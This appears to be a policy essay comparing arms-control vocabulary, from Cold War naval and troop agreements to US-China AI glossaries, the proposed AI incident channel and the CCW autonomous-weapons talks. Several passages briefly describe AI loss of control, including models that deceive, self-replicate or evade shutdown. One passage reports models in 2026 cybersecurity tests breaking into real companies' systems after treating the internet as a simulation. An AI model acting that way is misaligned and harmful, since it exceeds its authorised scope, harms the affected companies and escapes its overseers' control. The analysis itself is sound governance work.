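Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, crews must not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, shine searchlights at its bridge, or launch objects towards it. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must warn mariners by radio, normally three to five days ahead, of anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

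The agreement contains almost no numbers. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, and the text requires captains to keep "well clear". That phrase is as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's phrase for autonomous weapons, but it caused much less trouble. Naval officers everywhere already knew the international rules for preventing collisions. Officers from the two navies also met nearly every year to review individual incidents, so they could say which manoeuvres had come too close. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary in the 1980s, said that incidents had fallen from more than 100 a year to about 40. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the meetings continued after relations had worsened again.

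The navies did have one serious dispute over a definition, that of "innocent passage", the right of foreign ships under the law of the sea to cross a country's territorial waters. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, USS Yorktown and USS Caron, off Crimea. The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered the high seas, but the collisions happened in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Moscow allowed warships innocent passage only in certain lanes, a restriction Washington did not recognise. In September 1989 the two governments published a joint interpretation of the law. It gave warships the same right as other ships and treated the UN convention's list of forbidden activities as complete, so a ship's passage was innocent if it did nothing on the list. The Soviet Union changed its rules to match, and the bumping stopped.

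This is the clearest Cold War case of a definition settling a dispute. Both navies wanted a settlement because both sailed near other countries' coasts, and captains could tell from the definition what they were allowed to do.

### Numbers of troops

A large exercise near a border can hide preparations for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments agreed to announce their bigger exercises in Europe. A conference in Stockholm tightened the rules in 1986.

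| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | By voluntary invitation | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | On demand, with no right to refuse |

A Soviet general and an American one could use the word "stability" for years without noticing that they meant different things by it. A threshold of 13,000 troops means the same in Russian and English. The two generals could still disagree about whether an exercise had reached it, but an inspector could go and count tanks, and the generals did not have to agree on what exercises were for. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first time Moscow had accepted such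 a visit. Four months later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had far more intrusive inspections.

Troop numbers can also mislead. When the Soviet army held the exercise Zapad-81 near Poland with about 100,000 troops, Moscow announced the exercise but not its size. Later rules required foreign observers for exercises of 13,000 troops or more. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700, while Western governments estimated several times as many. Organisers can stay under such a threshold by counting one large exercise as several small ones, much as engineers can lower a hazard's rating by splitting it into smaller hazards.

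A numerical threshold can also miss activities that worry the other side. Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, mostly with staff officers and radios, so the Helsinki threshold of 25,000 troops didn't cover it. Historians still disagree about how much it frightened Moscow, but it worried some Soviet officials far more than a tank exercise would have. AI systems that advise commanders would be at least as hard to cover with a numerical threshold.

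### One word for two things

Russian has two common translations of "deterrence". *Ustrashenie* means intimidation. *Sderzhivanie* means holding back, and is also the usual Russian word for "containment", the American policy of resisting Soviet expansion. Soviet writers tended to use the first word for American strategy and the second for their own. An American who said that peace rested on deterrence could sound as if he were praising intimidation or announcing a plan to contain the Soviet Union. The Norwegian scholar Kristin Ven Bruusgaard showed in 2016 that the Russian meaning had since widened: "strategic deterrence" includes non-nuclear and even non-military pressure, and continues during a war.

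Western strategists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means making someone act or making them stop. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, uses *weishe*, the Chinese word for deterrence, to cover both. An American who hears that China wants a stronger "deterrent" may therefore think only of preventing an attack, when the speaker also means forcing a concession. The phrase "strategic deterrent capabilities" can also mislead, because Chinese military writers include conventional missiles, space systems and information operations in it. Kulacki (2024), in *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy*, describes a colleague who misread the phrase after hearing it quoted at a panel discussion.

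Clearly distinguishing deterrence from compellence wouldn't remove every difficulty. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) cites Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua University, who said that if one side starts a conventional attack and the other threatens to use nuclear weapons to stop it, the threat is hard to classify as either. Li also said that Americans call an actor a threat when it has both the ability and the intention to harm them, while Chinese officials treat any dangerous situation as a "security challenge", whatever anyone intends. So a statement such as "this weapon is not aimed at you" would reassure American listeners more than Chinese ones.

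The meaning of "strategic stability", a state in which nobody gains by attacking first, has changed in a different way. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev issued a joint statement that tied it to removing incentives for a first strike, and named practical steps such as putting fewer warheads on each missile. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads for the same reason, but it never took effect. In 2016 the Russian and Chinese presidents said the military meaning was too narrow and added political conditions, including non-interference in other countries' affairs. In 1990 the phrase had described how to avoid nuclear war, but in 2019 an American military manual, quoted in *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), said that using nuclear weapons could bring about "the restoration of strategic stability".

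Governments disagree about what computer security should protect. American officials speak of "cybersecurity", which means protecting networks and the data on them, while Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers what people read. The threats listed in a 2009 agreement among Russia, China and their Central Asian partners include the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and their "spiritual, moral and cultural" life. An American diplomat would regard restricting such information as censorship.

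Experts tried to bridge this difference with a dictionary. In 2011 the EastWest Institute, an American research group, and Moscow State University published agreed definitions of 20 cyber terms, and a second edition added 20 more. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on warning channels for threats involving "information and communications technologies", a neutral phrase that committed neither side to the other's term. Washington used one of the channels in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. By then hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, and websites had published them. The break-in was a breach of cybersecurity, but much of the damage came from the public reading genuine messages, which is closer to what Russian officials mean by a threat to information security. The neutral wording had helped the two governments set up a way to communicate,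 but it had not given them a shared view of the threat.

Governments sometimes leave a word vague on purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or "control" over them, to anyone. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany and other NATO countries and read the treaty as allowing this, because American officers held the weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes an understanding that the United States and the Soviet Union reached between 1964 and 1966, which preserved NATO's arrangements, denied West Germany nuclear weapons of its own, and opened the way to the treaty. Russia has more recently called the American deployments a violation. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) objects that the negotiating record shows Soviet officials accepting them. Both governments could accept the vague word while they wanted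 the same result, but once Russia no longer did, it could easily use that vagueness to accuse the United States.

### Two glossaries

American and Chinese scientists tried to prevent such confusion with the National Academies' *English-Chinese Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, published in 2008. They belonged to two groups that had met for almost 20 years to discuss arms control. Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first American hydrogen bomb, and the Chinese weapons scientist Hu Side guided the work. The groups took up the project in April 2006, the Chinese side drafted a first list of terms, and the two sides settled the text in November 2007 after meetings in Beijing and many emails.

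The book has about 1,000 terms. Most needed only a translation, and others got a common definition. A smaller group had several meanings even within one language, so the book gives more than one definition for these. Where the sides could not agree, they wanted each to at least know how the other used the word.

The National Academies text distinguishes the Chinese and American meanings of "active defense." The Chinese meaning is a whole strategy of counter-attacking only after the enemy has struck, while the American meaning is limited attacks to deny an enemy a position. In missile defence, the term means destroying incoming missiles. A reader who didn't know the Chinese meaning could badly misjudge a Chinese white paper. The entry on "dissuasion" explains that in American usage it meant discouraging rivals from competing in military power at all, while the French word *dissuasion* means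 deterrence.

The entry on deterrence is less useful. It translates the word as *weishe* and defines it as "prevention from action by fear of the consequences", which is the Pentagon's dictionary definition. A separate entry translates compellence as *weibi*. An American reader would not learn from either entry that Chinese strategists often use *weishe* for both concepts. "Crisis stability" and "arms race stability" are translated but not defined.

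The five official nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States), known as the P5, set up a working group in 2011, led by China, to write a glossary of their own. It was meant to make their consultations on nuclear matters more efficient, according to their joint statement, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015), completed after three meetings in Beijing, defines 227 terms in four languages. Its foreword says that it has no legal status.

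The glossary is strong on technical matters. Its chapter on non-proliferation has 55 entries, 16 of them about inspections and other checks. Because *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security" in Chinese, the glossary uses *ānquán* for nuclear safety and *ānbǎo* for nuclear security. The Russian word *bezopasnost* also has both meanings, so the Russian text adds the word "physical" to mark security. People writing about AI in Chinese could borrow the distinction between *ānquán* and *ānbǎo*.

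The five governments' glossary has one entry in its section on strategic policy, "nuclear parity", meaning that two countries' forces appear roughly equal. The English index has no entry for "deterrence" or "strategic stability", although the governments had used "strategic stability" in joint statements, as the Russian arms control specialist Alexei Arbatov notes. The working group operated by consensus, so any government could keep a term out. The American and Chinese scientists could print two meanings side by side because they were not writing on behalf of their governments.

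The second edition of the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (P5 Working Group, 2022) added 60 terms after four more meetings. Three are in the section on strategic policy, including "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a country that faces nuclear attack or the threat of it. That section has no entry for the better-known "negative security assurances", which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against a country. The five states disagree about these. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, while the others attach conditions to their promises.

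There is little evidence that either glossary changed a negotiation. The National Academies says that its glossary led to the P5 glossary, but a P5 official told Hoell and Persbo that the idea came from treaty talks between Washington and Moscow. The Academies' project page mentions later reviews of its glossary's impact but gives no example of a misunderstanding it prevented. Critics quoted by Hoell and Persbo complained that the P5 had borrowed existing definitions and avoided disarmament. The official replied that the five governments reaffirmed earlier work by adopting the same definitions. That reply is fair for terms inspectors use, since a dispute about what counts as "special fissionable material" could wreck an inspection.

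The five nuclear-weapon states submitted the first edition of their glossary to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2015 and the second to the one in 2022. Both conferences ended without an agreed final document because of disputes that shared definitions could not have resolved. The first failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the second because Russia rejected text about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied.

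Officials thought more highly of the talks in which the five exchange their nuclear doctrines and question one another about them. Officials from all five told Hoell and Persbo that these talks had "immense value". Questions can uncover differences that nobody thought to put in a dictionary, but when pressed in 2020, the officials declined to give an example of a misunderstanding they had cleared up, so outsiders have to take their word for it.

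Defining a term is hard even when nobody disagrees on policy. *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”* (Zhu, 2025) compares 17 proposed translations of the term, which means measures against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. China's standard technical term uses a word for mechanical breakdown, which leaves out human error and bad policy. Other candidates use *shikong*, "loss of control", which some scholars think covers both machines and people. Zhu thinks specialists must agree on a term before talks on the subject can move from private experts to officials.

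### When talks helped, and how far AI differs

Talks worked best when both governments already wanted to avoid the same event. Neither navy gained from a collision, and neither superpower wanted to pay for an unlimited defence race. Without that shared interest, even contact could stop. The P5 held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018 because relations had deteriorated. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of the Possible* observes that the P5 process never had the power to counter the kind of hostility that the crisis in Ukraine produced. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* says that agreements on strategic weapons came relatively easily in the friendlier years around the end of the Cold War.

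Participants' influence at home also mattered. Pugwash could influence Soviet policy only because some of its Soviet members advised the leadership. The naval officers who reviewed incidents could change how their captains sailed. A Chinese or American AI researcher may understand a rival's concerns very well but have no similar way to influence the people who buy weapons.

During the Cold War, 35 governments agreed on troop numbers at Helsinki and Stockholm, though most belonged to one of two alliances. For AI, the number of signatories is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of counting anything except chips. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that military power could be harder for a rival to judge when it depends more on software. An inspector can check a declaration of 12,700 soldiers by counting them, but has nothing to count when a government declares that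 a model is "under human control".

This makes the Incidents at Sea Agreement a better guide than the ABM Treaty. It regulated how ships behaved in front of witnesses, so it would apply equally well to a ship steered by software. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recommends judging current proposals as confidence-building measures of this kind, since they would not restrain either country's AI development. An agreement on behaviour would do little about a model that misbehaves where nobody outside is watching, the case that worries AI safety researchers.

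Cold War governments also owned the navies, armies and missile forces covered by the agreements they signed, so Moscow and Washington could give orders to every captain. But private companies build the most capable AI models, and they define catastrophic harm and schedule new releases themselves. A government can sign on their behalf only if it is ready to regulate them, and a rival would want to know whether it was.

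The last difference is that AI models change faster than missile defenses did. Interceptors in 1972 still did roughly what they had done in 1964, so an argument from the Pugwash meetings was still relevant when the treaty negotiators needed it. The 2008 nuclear glossary took two years to write, after almost two decades of meetings between the people who wrote it. An AI glossary written at that pace would describe models that developers had already replaced.

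## The US-China talks on AI and their glossaries

American and Chinese specialists have tried to keep up with AI by publishing their glossaries in instalments. They take part in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. The group had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

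The participants are scholars and technology experts, including some former officials. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two of the Americans, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, describe what such a group can do. Edelman says officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so outsiders can try out ideas that governments can disown.

Each team wanted to know exactly what the other meant by its terms, so each wrote its own glossary without needing the other's consent to the entries. Neither glossary is official, though both draw heavily on government documents.

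Brookings (2024) published the first American instalment in August 2024, nine more terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese team also published three instalments. The nine terms published in March came out of a meeting in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk there and then each defined nine.

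### Weapons and human control

The American list uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts quote their government's division of such weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

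- It is lethal.
- No person can intervene at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and expands its functions beyond what people can predict.

A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself, but that its crew can call back, is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features in the Chinese definition, so China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons while giving up very little.

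The Chinese experts define "meaningful human control" more strictly than the American ones. They note that it isn't an official military term, and take it to mean that people confirm the machine's work at critical points, including just before a strike. The American definition requires operators to make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. A warship's defences that fire automatically at a salvo of missiles could meet the American definition if the crew understood the system when they switched it on, but would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirms each shot.

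### An "existential" event that most people survive

The American experts call a risk catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or immediately put at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use, even if only temporarily. They define existential risk the same way, but for the whole world instead of one country.

An event could thus be existential if it permanently injured 1.6 billion people and left 6.6 billion unharmed. A software failure that shut down half of the world's infrastructure for a day would also qualify, even if it injured no one. Read literally, the test for a national catastrophe may cover the blackout of April 2025, which cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for hours.

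The population threshold, by contrast, is very high. Twenty per cent of Americans is about 68 million people, more than a million times the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's AI law.

These definitions are a problem because the American glossary is supposed to show Chinese readers what Americans mean. AI safety researchers usually reserve "existential" for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A Chinese official who heard an American researcher use the word and then looked it up in the glossary would underestimate the warning.

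The thresholds come from nuclear strategy. The glossary's footnotes for the two definitions, 43 and 44, both cite page 175 of *How Much Is Enough?*, by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who were colleagues in Robert McNamara's Pentagon. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book shows that it gives McNamara's later level for "assured destruction" as 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of industry, the same as the glossary's thresholds. The reason for choosing these thresholds is not documented.

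McNamara's figures are an odd source for a definition of catastrophe, because he was estimating what would deter Moscow, not what a society could survive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes the assumptions behind them as arbitrary.

The glossary's test is also easier to meet, because a catastrophe requires only one of the two kinds of damage that assured destruction required. Enthoven and Smith's office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15% of the Soviet population and destroy 59% of industry. That damage fell short of McNamara's standard but would meet the glossary's if industry counts as infrastructure.

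### Two meanings of "loss of control"

On 20 January 2026 Tsinghua CISS posted a paper on "loss of control", and Brookings added one term to its list, almost certainly the same phrase. The American experts define it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system is misaligned or can deceive, improve itself and replicate itself.

The Chinese paper, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is by Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established Chinese definition of *shīkòng* (loss of control) as applied to AI and started from the word's ordinary meaning, the opposite of control. Li defines an AI system as out of control if it does not operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee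 it and intervene.

Li also applies "loss of control" to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. If extremists used an AI model to learn how to make such weapons, existing controls on the weapons would fail. This idea comes from China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which also describes AI that becomes self-aware, copies itself and competes with people for power. Chinese usage of the term therefore covers both AI safety researchers' fear of such AI and arms control specialists' concern with the spread of weapons.

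| Event | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down | Yes | Yes |
| A model pursues the wrong goal, and its operators notice and stop it | No | Yes |
| A terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making nerve gas | No | Yes |
| Jamming cuts the link to a drone, which completes its attack as planned | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally |

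Both definitions are loose. Armies buy drones that can finish an attack without a communications link, for example, and a commander would say that such a drone was under control because it did what the commander planned.

The American entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" uses "control" in another sense. People have lost control of the crisis, though an AI-powered weapon may be working perfectly. The entry covers both a technical chain reaction that governments can't quickly halt and the deliberate use of such a weapon when governments have little idea which of their actions will escalate the conflict.

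Li suggests that control might be defined more exactly by borrowing two legal tests that international courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" of a group if it helps to organise or plan the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice used the effective control test to find that the United States was not responsible for crimes by the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and trained. Li suggests replacing the armed group in these tests with "the AI system".

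Suppose an army builds a hundred drones, plans their mission and sends them into a valley, where one selects a farm as a target and strikes it. The army had overall control but not effective control, since nobody ordered that strike. But by that stricter test, the army didn't control any strike where a drone selected the target on its own, including the ones that hit enemy tanks.

The analogy could also weaken the law. A state is responsible for what its soldiers do even when they disobey orders, and a drone is closer to the state's soldiers or equipment than to a foreign militia. A government that treated its drones as an outside group could argue that it had no effective control over the farm strike and was therefore not responsible for it.

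### Ānquán

Li's paper, which is in both Chinese and English, also shows that the Chinese word *ānquán* can be translated in two ways. It becomes "safety" in the title of the governance framework and in "safety guardrails", but "security" in a sentence about threats to world peace. More confusingly, the 2024 Chinese glossary calls for AI development on the premise of "ensuring social security", which here means public safety, not pensions.

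In English, "AI safety" usually suggests models that misbehave, while "AI security" suggests theft, hacking or hostile states. American news reports on the channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 called it an "AI safety channel", but Lonergan describes the American proposal as a way to report national security incidents. A Chinese translator could use *ānquán* for both "safety" and "security". The word also has a broader meaning in China. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security.

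An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to discuss AI *ānquán* when one expects to talk about runaway models and the other about politically harmful content. They could avoid this misunderstanding simply by each listing the events that worry them.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes their results as "modest". Hass calls the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and says that, because of poor diplomatic preparation, the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they might achieve.

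The clearest statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in Xiao and colleagues' collection, considers this a clear red line. The line is narrow, because a system that filters satellite data and alerts a president to incoming missiles doesn't decide to use nuclear weapons, although it could largely determine the decision. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two governments to look for the risks at each stage of the process.

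Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that no official dialogue on AI followed for more than two years. Then, in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two presidents also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and, in September, in People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The American glossary uses "strategic stability" much as arms control specialists do, for a condition in which neither side has reason to attack. The presidents apparently used it more broadly than their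 own specialists do, to mean good relations in general, including trade.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, and the Americans proposed a system for reporting incidents. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except in how they describe the subject of the talks.

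| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so they could misread the dialogue's name. In the Chinese glossary of 2024, the abbreviation "SI" stands for swarm intelligence, the ability of many simple machines to achieve something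 complex together.

The two names have probably done no harm so far, because the White House applies its term to AI as a whole. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting also said that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an outside assessment, notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

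Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes his wording as "any military decisions that SI make makes".

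This covers every military decision, whereas the 2024 statement covered only nuclear ones. But it requires less of people, because being "involved" is a lower standard than having "control". An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved, and so is a sailor who switches on an automatic defence system. The Pentagon could accept this wording without changing any weapon, because people are already expected to activate autonomous weapons under its directive. An arms control specialist might read the wording as a promise to limit such weapons. A safety researcher would notice that it doesn't address whether anyone could stop a model that ignored its orders.

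The two presidents were also far apart on policy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation during the same trip.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as pending on 17 November, and the agreement Bessent announced after Shenzhen was between the presidents.

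### What counts as an incident

Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. The two governments' public statements do not define a serious incident or explain who would receive a warning and what would happen next.

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a channel that would fill part of the gap. The channel would cover misuse by people who do not work for a state, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. It would be voluntary and carry only technical information. Officials would use it regularly in calm periods so that it would work in an emergency. The two governments would use other channels for clearly hostile acts traced to a state.

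The last rule makes sense, because a government is unlikely to report its own attack. But applying it requires knowing who was responsible, which can take weeks, while a warning is most useful in the first hours. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models in a large hacking campaign. Someone who saw only the first stolen files could not have known whether to call Beijing about a shared problem or complain to it about an attack.

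The two glossaries would also classify some incidents differently. In the cybersecurity tests of 2026, models broke into real companies' systems, in the main cases because they treated the internet as a simulation. Under Li's definition that is loss of control, since the models did something nobody intended. Under the American definition it depends on whether people who hadn't noticed a break-in were "unable" to oversee the model. A duty officer in Beijing might therefore report an event that an officer in Washington would leave out, and Chinese officials might then suspect the Americans of hiding incidents.

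Even if the two sides agreed on a threshold, each would be reluctant to describe its own failures, because doing so would also reveal what its models can do. Bessent presented the proposal as a move from "opaque to more transparency". The American glossary describes transparency by how much information is available about a system. In the Chinese glossary, transparency must not harm national interests. Only the Chinese definition includes this exception, though American officials would probably withhold the same secrets.

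It is also unclear whether a military accident belongs on the AI channel or a military crisis line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If a Chinese naval drone malfunctioned and rammed an American ship, the drone crew's superiors might call the American navy while other officials wondered whether to use the AI channel. If both groups called and gave conflicting accounts, the result could be worse than a single call.

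Regular meetings could settle such questions in advance. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are an imperfect model because they stopped during the kind of tension that makes an accident most dangerous. China cancelled them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

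### Whether the dialogue changed anything

The participants claim only fairly modest influence. Sun calls Track II a supplementary channel that helps build expert consensus, which can eventually support official talks. Edelman hopes it gives officials better ideas than they would otherwise have. Xiao says that experts on both sides share many concerns and that their meetings reduce misunderstanding.

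The best evidence of the dialogue's influence is the incident channel. In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao suggested that the two countries strengthen communication about major AI incidents. Four months later the presidents agreed to set up a channel for this. But the Americans proposed it in September, after AI models had broken into real companies' systems over the summer and while other groups were recommending similar arrangements, so the proposal could have come about without the dialogue.

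The official statements probably did not take their wording from the glossaries. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop on nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, two years before the statement by Biden and Xi. China called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and the Chinese glossary of 2024 repeated the phrase almost exactly. Where a glossary matches the official language, the experts seem to have been quoting their governments.

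The Geneva talks are also evidence against the dialogue having had a large effect. American and Chinese experts had been meeting for more than four years by then, yet the officials still arrived with different agendas. A defender of the dialogue could reply that the American glossary appeared three months too late, and that nobody can make officials consult outside experts. But that means the dialogue's influence depends on officials wanting its help.

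The dialogue continued through the two years when the governments held no official talks on AI, so people on each side still knew whom to ask. Showing that this mattered would require records of who briefed the officials and which drafts they used. Historians found such evidence for the Pugwash scientists of the Cold War, but only decades later.

### Defining risk as a way of competing

Dong Ting, who also works at CISS, doubts that definitions of AI risk can be neutral. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) tries to explain why experts from many countries keep agreeing at conferences that AI could be disastrous, yet their countries then go back to competing. Dong argues that nobody can yet prove which danger is greatest, so whoever persuades others to accept their definition of risk gains power over the rules that follow.

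In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies essential partners in any solution. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies also frame safety to their own advantage when they promote the tests on which their own models perform well.

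The dispute over "super intelligence" fits this argument, since one government announced an agreed name and the other declined to print it. The glossaries fit it less well, because neither side kept to the role Dong gave it. Li's definition of loss of control includes weapons knowledge reaching terrorists, an inconvenient risk for China, where DeepSeek and other companies publish models that anyone can download and run without the maker's filters. Li also quotes a Chinese government-backed scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control, which is more dramatic than anything in the American list.

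Dong could answer that even a definition that burdens a country's own companies shows how advanced they are. But then any definition would serve that country's interests, which makes the argument hard to test. It would be easier to test as a prediction about bargaining. If Dong is right, each government should try to write the channel's rules so that its rival's typical failures count as incidents and its own do not. The Americans might push for the rules to cover incidents caused by freely downloadable models, and the Chinese for them to cover incidents caused by models that their makers don't release for download.

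Dong proposes giving up the search for a single definition and letting different approaches compete and learn from one another. The parallel glossaries already work like this, and readers benefit from having both. But an incident channel needs a single threshold, because an official who must decide quickly whether to call Beijing can't use two at once.

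## Human control in the UN talks and the military AI summits

In Geneva, any one of the 128 governments in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a text on autonomous weapons, whereas a US-China incident channel needs only two governments to agree on a threshold. The CCW is a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. States adopted the newest protocol in 2003, and many governments now want a sixth, on autonomous weapons.

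### Who decides in Geneva

The members decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. Observers may attend but have no vote. They include states that have not joined, international organisations and civil society groups, according to Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026). The consensus rule makes agreement hard, but it helps keep the main military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are members, and none of them would welcome a forum where the others could outvote it. Iran and North Korea have not joined.

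Members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. Over the next three years, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings on a single draft that he kept revising. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

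### The definition

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person set the target's parameters. It also covers weapons that only damage objects or injure people, so the word "lethal" in the official name excludes very little.

By September the definition depended on what a system "is capable of". On the last day, Robert in den Bosch put on record his understanding that the group had considered and not adopted proposals to go by a system's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew confirmed every shot, because it can also fire automatically.

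In den Bosch also explained how the definition applies when people choose the targets. If officers pick out a particular tank formation and send a drone to attack it, the drone appears to fall outside the definition. If they send the same drone to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the drone selects the targets and the definition covers it. China joined the consensus on this distinction, which is much more usable than its own list of five features that make a weapon "unacceptable".

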